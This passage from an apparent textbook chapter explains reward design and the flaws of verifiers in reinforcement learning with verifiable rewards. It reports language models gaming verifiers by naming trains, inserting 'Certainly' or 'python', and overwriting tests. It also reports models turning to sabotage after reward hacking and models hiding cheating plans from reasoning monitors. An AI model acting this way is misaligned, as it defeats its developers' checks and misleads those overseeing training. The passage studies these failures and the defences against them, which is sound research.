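An action with f = 0.8 earns about 1.39, and one with f = 0.5 earns 0. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) adapted this idea to work without an expert. Their classifier compares the agent's own successful episodes with its failures, and they add the resulting reward to a sparse reward for success. They prove that the agent still aims for success with this added reward in environments without randomness. A large pretrained robot policy learned about twice as fast with it. The method needs no demonstrations, but someone still has to label each episode as a success or a failure.

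### Learning a reward from comparisons

A backflip by a simulated robot is hard to demonstrate, and it is unclear how to write a reward for one. But most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgements to train a neural network that predicts reward. While the agent practises, a person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of its behaviour. The network learns to predict these choices, and the agent uses the network's output as its reward.

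The network gives a reward to every step. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these rewards over two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2, the probability that the person picks clip 1 is 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2, so a choice that the network rated as unlikely changes the network more.

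Only the difference between R₁ and R₂ affects the prediction, so adding 0.2 to the reward for every step doesn't change it when the clips are equally long, even though the same bonus kept the corridor robot from its dock. A designer can't rule out such a constant from comparisons alone, and has to either set it some other way or make every episode the same length so that it doesn't matter.

Teaching the backflip took about 900 pieces of human feedback and about an hour of a person's time, according to DeepMind (2017). In their main experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. To save effort, they trained several reward networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement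 Learning Tasks* (2019).

People's judgements sometimes worked better than a game's own reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* attributes this to people giving more helpful guidance along the way. People can also ask for something the game's score doesn't reward, such as keeping level with the other cars in a racing game instead of passing them.

But the agent learns to satisfy the judge, even when the judge is wrong. One robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Here the network could predict people's choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. The network can also misjudge behaviour that no one has compared yet, and an agent may find such behaviour during training. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, cite this weakness along with the cost and subjectivity of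 human comparisons.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design keeps the hand-written reward but doesn't take it literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, and she writes a reward function that works well on them. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and may drive into it if it maximises her reward function as written.

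Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to good behaviour in training:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

The true return is the return the robot would get under the true reward after training on the written one, and β measures the designer's competence. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are likely, given the reward Alice wrote. The training maps have no lava, so true rewards that differ only in the value of lava explain her choice equally well, and the robot can learn how she values grass but not lava.

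The robot's behaviour also depends on how it plans under this uncertainty. Suppose crossing one square of lava saves four steps with a reward of −1 each, and the robot considers lava values of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. Compared with going round, crossing would then change the total reward by −6, 4 or 14. The average is 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward still drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case, −6, and it goes round. They point out that the same caution would make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that it could ask the designer instead.

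In simulations on maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. It still did better when it had no category for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The benefit was smaller when the written reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. These tests used simulated designers and a true reward that was always a weighted sum of known features. There is better evidence for the premise that people write rewards for the situations they have in mind, since over half the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote rewards that failed in the hardest layout.

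### Eureka: a language model writes the code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error that most practitioners use. Their program, also called Eureka, repeats these steps:

1. *Generate.* The language model GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define its states and actions. It writes 16 reward functions, each with named components.
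2. *Train.* The program trains an agent on every reward function that runs, and scores each agent with a *fitness function*, which is the task metric.
3. *Read the statistics.* For the best reward function, the program lists how the value of each component and the fitness score changed during training.
4. *Revise.* GPT-4 receives this list with the code and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka tries up to 400 reward functions per task, over five runs of five rounds each. In one example, GPT-4's first attempt rewarded a robot hand for keeping its fingertips away from the object it was supposed to turn. A revised version rewarded closeness and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The statistics on each reward component help GPT-4 make such repairs. When it received only the fitness scores, the average result on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

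On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka beat rewards written by experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 overall. Eureka also searched through hundreds of candidates, while the comparison used only a single human-written function. But the training settings favoured the experts, since other researchers had tuned those settings to suit the human rewards.

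Eureka still needs a person to supply a simulator, readable code, a description of the task and, most importantly, the fitness function F. It searches for the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), as in the formal version of the designer's problem. On the 20 two-handed tasks, F was a test of success, so Eureka replaced the dense rewards that help an agent learn but not the human-written definition of success.

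If there is no fitness function, a person can watch the agent and describe what to change. Ma, Liang and colleagues taught a humanoid to run this way. It ran a little slower than the one trained with Eureka's ordinary reward, but a large majority of 20 volunteers preferred its gait.

### Reward Design Agent: a model also watches the video

A success score doesn't distinguish a robot that pushes a package to its destination from one that throws it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces Eureka's fitness function with GPT-5, which can analyse video. The model splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions. After training, it scores videos of each agent on every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. The program keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and the model uses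 its explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it with both hands. An early version of the agent got the package to the goal by leaning on it with its torso. In response to the weak hand contact, GPT-5 multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact score of whichever hand touched it less, so the agent earned none of that reward unless it used both hands. During the search, the agent's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

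Lee and colleagues tested the method on 12 tabletop tasks and four whole-body tasks for humanoids. "Alignment" here means how well the agent followed the instruction, which another model, GPT-4.1, rated from video. Eureka used the same language model and amount of computation as their method.

| Source of reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
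| Experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The video analysis accounts for most of the difference. On two of the tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, while splitting the instruction into subtasks mainly improved success.

The alignment scores may not be fully reliable. One OpenAI model guided the search and another graded the results, so both may miss the same problems. Videos also don't show everything that matters, such as how hard a care robot presses on a patient's arm. The method also struggled when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it.

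### When generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied rewards that a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote for sparse-reward tasks on a grid, such as fetching a key and opening a door. They compared a reward function written in a single attempt with one that the model revised up to three times after short training runs. These are the average success rates over ten runs on four of the nine grid tasks:

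| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large room | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava wall | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, agents did best with no shaping. In the key-and-door task, one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, which is another example of the loitering bonus. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever gives a discounted return of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal in this family of games gives at most 1.

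It is less clear how much the revisions themselves helped. The prompts for revision included a list of common mistakes, which the model didn't have on its first attempt. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions this list and a full description of the environment, the benefit of revising varied across three language models and two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

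Generated rewards also vary a great deal between runs. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka and their own method, which generates its own success measures, ten times on each of five robot tasks. On average, both did worse than the original hand-written rewards on every task. The best of the ten runs often did better than the original, but picking it requires a measure of success that the designer can trust. The study used a very small model, GPT-4.1 nano, so stronger models may be more reliable.

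### What people still have to supply

| Method | What it removes | What someone still supplies | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Writing the reward | Demonstrations | The inferred reward fits the demonstrations but fails elsewhere |
| Preference learning | Writing the reward | Comparisons | The agent learns to look good to the judge |
| Inverse reward design | Foreseeing every situation | A reward that works in training, and a range of possible true rewards | The agent avoids anything new, good or bad |
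| Eureka | Writing and tuning dense rewards | A simulator and a success measure | The agent succeeds in a way nobody wanted |
| Reward Design Agent | Writing the success measure | A simulator, an instruction and a model to judge videos | The agent exploits what the model overlooks |

Most of these methods move the designer's work from writing rewards to judging behaviour. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, as with the backflip. It helps much less with tasks like Christiano's original picture, where the judge can't see what went wrong. The same problem arises when language models judge other models' answers.

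Habitats goes further and drops the preset task. Language models write a varied population of reward functions, and the method keeps a reward function if the agent trained on it scores higher on it than every other agent and random play. In a simple card environment, a program that learned to switch between the kept agents did better on new tasks after 10,000 episodes than agents trained from scratch did after 20,000. The existing skills made new rewards easier to learn from, but they didn't determine what those rewards should be, and Bolouri and colleagues had to define the ten new tasks themselves.

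In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used language models to write rewards for winning races with good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a model compared videos and driving data from five trained agents, and one of the researchers commented on the winner of that comparison. The model's choices matched those of human judges on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% on which the judges agreed with one another.

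The written comments were harder to replace. When people wrote them, all ten runs produced an agent that drove acceptably, and three of the ten beat the hand-tuned Gran Turismo Sophy. When a language model wrote them, only three runs produced an acceptable agent, and one beat Sophy. The researchers judged acceptability by two hand-picked proxies, how long a car spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track.

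## What goes wrong when a program checks a language model's answers?

Developers use programs called verifiers to train language models to reason. A verifier can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or run the model's code on test inputs. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to a training project called Tülu 3, and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

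### From ten answers to one update

In RLVR, the language model is the policy and each answer is an episode. A common algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt, such as a maths problem.
2. Have the model write a group of answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Run the verifier, which gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Compare each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
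5. Adjust the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r))/std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Programs add a tiny constant to it, so that they never divide by zero.)

Suppose two of ten answers are correct, and the verifier also accepts one wrong answer. The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.458. All three accepted answers get an advantage of 0.7/0.458, or about +1.53, and the other seven get about −0.65. The update therefore reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each correct one.

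Accepting a wrong answer matters even more on a problem that the model can't yet solve. If the wrong answer is the only one of the ten that passes, its advantage is +3. If the verifier accepts all ten answers or none, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group, just as the corridor robot learns nothing if it never reaches its dock.

RLVR seemed to avoid the difficulties of reward design. It rewards only success, so there are no shaping terms to balance, and it has no human judge to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey's claim that RLVR practically eliminates reward hacking because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

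A verifier is still a hand-written reward function. A verifier for maths problems has to find the final answer in a page of text and decide whether it is mathematically equal to the reference answer. A verifier for programs usually runs a handful of tests, and a wrong program that passes them gets the same reward as a correct one. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the problem the designer had in mind.

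### Correct answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

Rule-based maths verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a verifier that compares text treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the answer key. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Such errors slow learning and can lower the model's final performance, but they don't reward wrong answers.

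Tests for code more often err by accepting wrong programs. An automated attacker found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems.

How much harm these errors do depends on whether they are random. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

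J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so the difference, J, is 0.7. As long as J is above zero, correct answers earn more, and the model should still learn in the right direction, but more slowly. At J = 0, the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and below zero it trains the model to give wrong answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on simple Python problems. In their main experiment, they flipped every test result for a group of answers with probability p, making a new random draw each time the model attempted a problem. In the group of ten above, a flip turns the advantages of +1.53 into −1.53 and −0.65 into +0.65. If p is 0.2, the average advantage of an accepted answer falls to 0.6 × 1.53, or about 0.92, but stays positive.

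Later papers cite this study as evidence that RLVR tolerates about 15% random noise. Without noise, the model scored 0.890. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that at every noise level tested up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. These figures come from three to six runs per setting and only 90 test problems, so the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly three points at 20% noise.

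Flipping the results for single answers did more harm than flipping them for whole groups, probably because it changes which answers in a group score higher than the others. At a noise level of 10%, flipping single answers lowered the best scores of two models by roughly three to five points, while flipping whole groups lowered them by at most one. The effect of noise also varies between models. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% without noise, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

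It is optimistic to assume that a checker's errors are random, because a model can learn to exploit a mistake that the checker makes every time. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a small language model that guessed whether each program would pass. The score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the reward from this judge kept rising. With a larger judge, the score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. There was only one run with each judge.

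### One word that ruined a model's arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added repeatable errors of this kind to an otherwise exact verifier. They trained models to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the share of new sums each model solved after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
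| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

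The models learned to work around the rejected format, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English and almost all of their answers were initially in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

The two accepted words had such different effects because the models used them differently. A model only had to put "Certainly" in front of its usual working, but when the models used "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, since they couldn't run it. The reward strengthened this habit until the models did this instead of the arithmetic.

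Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a phrase, which is the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of answers that contain the phrase. It is positive if those answers are better than average. They then trained models on verifiers that accepted any answer with a particular three-word phrase. Four of the results show how the outcome depends on this number and on how common the phrase was at the start:

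| Accepted phrase | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "reason step by" was common and was associated with bad answers, so training amplified it until the model did little except repeat its instructions. "Let me verify" was also associated with bad answers, but it was rarer and disappeared before it did any damage.

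A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct answer, the results got worse. The risk also depends on how consistently the verifier rewards an error. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, those answers received an average reward of 0.5, while correct answers always received 1, and the models learned almost normally.

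These were artificial errors in a simple task. The same pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. However, one model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during this training, so the flaw did not harm it.

### Naming the trains instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied an unintended flaw in the usual verifier for logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, gives each train's direction, and asks for a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

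To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues run each one again on a copy of the puzzle with every train and car renamed. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original but fails on the copy.

| Model | Solved in the hardest quarter | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
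| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 84 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |

(For GPT-5 mini at high effort, the counts by difficulty add up to 83, not 84.)

Raising the "effort" setting, which makes the model reason more before it answers, led GPT-5 mini to take more shortcuts but also to find many more real solutions. In the hardest quarter of the puzzles, shortcuts rose from none to 24% of puzzles, while correct rules rose from 8% to 44%. The model took most of its shortcuts on these puzzles.

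In some answers, the model phrased the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has one of ten named cars. Helff and colleagues interpret this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. But the puzzle asks for a rule, so the model may only have been following the required format.

The comparison between models suggests, but doesn't prove, that RLVR causes the behaviour. The eight models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR took no shortcuts, but the researchers had to guess how OpenAI's models were trained. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

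Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps each, rewarding one on the original puzzles and the other on the renamed versions. They scored both models both ways, with a maximum reward of 10. For the model trained on the original puzzles, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original puzzles kept rising while its score on the renamed ones stalled, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the model trained on the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero, because a list of names no longer earned any reward.

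### Leaky tests that did little damage

Programming tests also have flaws. MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about a hundred more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used the two sets to measure how weak tests affect training. Zhang rewarded half the models for passing the original, "leaky" tests and half for passing the extra, "hardened" ones. The two groups were otherwise the same. Each consisted of five runs of a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 250 tasks for 400 steps. Zhang chose the main comparison in advance and scored all models with extra tests on 292 tasks they had not trained on.

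The models trained on hardened tests did only 0.20 percentage points better than those trained on leaky tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest gap that would count as harmless. Both groups improved by roughly two or three points over the untrained model. But the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so anyone who judged progress by that reward would have been misled.

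Throughout training, about 15% of the programs that passed the leaky tests failed the extra ones. Some of these programs were correct, because some extra tests reject correct code, use invalid inputs or run out of time. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 cases in the main experiment and found that 1,342 of the programs, or 48%, were wrong. That share was 69% under the first version of the audit's rules and fell as Zhang identified more faulty tests. In two other families of models, the share was 45% and 63%.

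The errors seem to predate training. On nine of the eleven tasks with the most persistent errors, the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs at least as often as the trained models, among programs that the leaky tests accepted. The share of falsely rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 in a follow-up with two of the families, though the follow-up could have missed a rise of about four percentage points in one of them.

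The small average could hide damage on particular tasks. On new tasks whose original tests were leaky, the Qwen models trained on leaky tests ended 1.6 points behind. But a second model family showed the opposite, and Zhang had not planned this comparison.

### Why did the shortcuts grow in one experiment only?

Both experiments rewarded wrong answers in the same way every time, yet only the train puzzles produced a growing gap. The OLMo model was almost five times the size of Zhang's Qwen model, which may have made it better at finding tricks. Pan and colleagues saw larger networks exploit flaws that smaller ones missed. Training length is a weaker explanation, because the gap in the train puzzles opened at around step 250 and Zhang saw no growth in 800 steps. (A step need not involve the same amount of data in both, so the comparison is rough.)

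The kind of flaw probably matters more. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on the next one. A leaky test accepts particular wrong programs for one task, and these have little in common with those that pass on other tasks. On the task with the most verified errors, all 55 wrong programs were different.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accepted errors spread. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact average gradient of the reward. Let g be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make correct answers more likely, h the same for accepted errors, and n for rejected answers. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then q grows exactly when

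(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common.

In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of answer. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so errors become more common only if they make up more than half of the accepted answers. In a neural network, the three kinds share parameters, and the threshold can be much lower. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correct answers became more common when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, correct answers became more common at first and then less common, and at 50% they declined throughout.

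This loosely fits Zhang's result, since only about 7% of the accepted programs were both falsely rewarded and actually wrong. It doesn't show that tests that let some wrong programs pass are safe for larger models or longer tasks, and Zhang doesn't claim it does.

### Copied cheating and padded explanations

A model can also learn to cheat before RLVR begins. Countdown-Code, a test environment that Khalifa and colleagues published in 2026, lets a model overwrite the tests that decide its reward. A separate score measures whether the model solved the task. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of eight models learned to cheat there through RLVR alone, and their scores on this separate measure stopped rising.

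Six models first learned from examples written by another model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of RLVR, and their true scores collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Removing examples that failed the real task prevented the inherited cheating.

In most studies of RLVR, researchers know at best whether the final answer was right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could also check the reasons exactly. Models had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depends on some of ten features, such as the user's role or the target of the action. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

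The exact reward combines *precision*, the share of cited features that mattered, with *recall*, the share of the necessary features that the model cited:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

If three features settle the decision and the model cites just those three, it scores 1. If it cites those three and five others, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its score is about 0.55. A looser verifier might check only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, and it would give both explanations full marks.

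Arunkumar and colleagues trained models with 4 billion parameters on the exact reward and on several flawed ones. Before this training, the exact score on new access-control programs was 0.731.

| What the verifier rewarded | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact precision and recall (two runs) | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features are enough (two runs) | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
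| Only the right decision | 0.714 |
| Exact reasons under a slightly outdated program (two runs) | 0.875 and 0.840 |

In one of the runs that rewarded citing enough features, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The flawed verifier gave a score of 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another verifier checked only the decision, which nearly every answer got right. As a result, in 137 of the 150 training steps, all the answers in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing.

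The researchers could partly predict these failures before training. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that checked only the decision preferred the worse explanation 50% of the time, the same as chance, and the one that required enough features did so 21% of the time. They also checked whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. For the same rate of wrong preferences, verifiers whose scores were too high did more than twice as much damage as those whose scores were too low.

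When the researchers repeated the work with different software and another model, the results pointed in the same direction, but the size of the damage changed. The damage from rewarding any sufficient list of features was about 0.22 in the original experiments and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the repeats. When the second model started from a higher skill level, the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some competence before it can exploit a flaw.

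### Cheating by frontier models

The most capable models often work as agents that can edit files and run programs, so they can tamper with the check. Models have overwritten tests, altered scoring functions and ended programs early to get a passing score, according to Helff and colleagues, whose evidence includes a June 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Frontier models differ widely in how often they exploit a weak check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 such models on tasks where a script grades an agent's use of tools, in which exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Making the graders harder to fool cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents succeeded at the real tasks as often as before.

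A model that learns to cheat on tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

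It therefore seems to matter whether the model treats its behavior as cheating. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the leaky-test experiment look like honest attempts, so rewarding them may not have this effect, though the experiment didn't test that.

Penalising a model for writing about its shortcuts can teach it to hide them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised too strongly for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning learned to leave out the plans and kept cheating.

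### More tests, and fuzzing before training

The obvious fix is to check answers more thoroughly. In Zhang's experiment, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of the false rewards. These sets are also easy to find. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and, among the programs that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra tests. This share predicted well where false rewards would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

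Adding tests can also introduce errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of software tasks in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected a correct solution. In Zhang's experiment, better tests made the training reward more accurate but hardly improved the model at the scale tested.

*Fuzzing* tests a program for flaws by feeding it large numbers of odd inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers before training starts. Ray's program generates tricky answers, runs them through a candidate verifier and a stricter one, and lists those that only the candidate accepts. A deliberately faulty maths verifier, which took the first number as the answer, accepted 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a clear "final answer" label cut this to 23%, and reading numbers strictly cut it to zero on the same cases.

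Such holes are easy to find without seeing the verifier's code. A simple search that used only the rewards found one within two tries in 94 of 100 trials on maths problems. In another test, a search that kept the highest-scoring answers reached an average reward of 0.967, but the stricter verifier marked only 15% of its answers correct.

Stricter verifiers may read fewer answer formats. When Ray ran 100 answers through two existing maths verifiers, the stricter one accepted no wrong answers and the other accepted ten, but the stricter one could read only 76 of the answers, while the other could read 90. The stricter verifier still accepted every correct answer in this test, but it might not on more varied material. Ray used toy tasks and no language model, so the study shows that fuzzing finds known kinds of bugs but doesn't show that it would catch what a capable model might discover.

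### Invariance checks and audits

Renaming the trains is an *invariance check*, which changes something that shouldn't affect a correct answer and tests whether the answer still works. This check removed the gap in Helff and colleagues' experiment, and it requires no human judgement once it is in place. But the designer has to know of a change that breaks the shortcut and leaves correct answers intact. For instance, renaming wouldn't reveal that a program fails on negative numbers.

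An *audit* compares some of the accepted answers with the truth. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer needs such outside information. Suppose two cases have the same verifier, model and prompts, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the training records follow the same pattern, and any alarm based on them must go off equally often. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the records alone can be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers.

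Their own correction changes the model to make errors found in audits less likely, but leaves out any part of the change that would alter how fast the overall acceptance rate rises. Under the theory's assumptions, this moves probability from accepted errors to correct answers.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace a row of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited about a quarter. Real tasks would be harder, because the model had practised both correct answers and this particular error beforehand, and the audits were always right.

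Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler approach, switching to a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to undo most of the damage from rewarding "Certainly" and from accepting answers close to the correct one. They needed it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by rewarding "python". Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

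No single fix has worked against every kind of error. Methods that correct for random noise failed on wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

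## How do language models explore when only the final answer is rewarded?

Even a perfect verifier gives a language model only one number for an answer that may run to thousands of words. Rewards are sparse in Montezuma's Revenge too, and many of the remedies are similar.

### One success in a hundred tries

As before, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries and writes eight answers per group. The probability that at least one of them is correct is

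1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

The other 92% of groups contain only failures. Larger groups help, but they cost more computation:

| Chance of success per try | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |

A problem that the model solves 99 times in 100 is equally uninformative, because all eight answers are correct in 92% of its groups. Gupta and Joshi note that the DAPO method discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward. This avoids useless updates, but the model still learns nothing from the hard problems.

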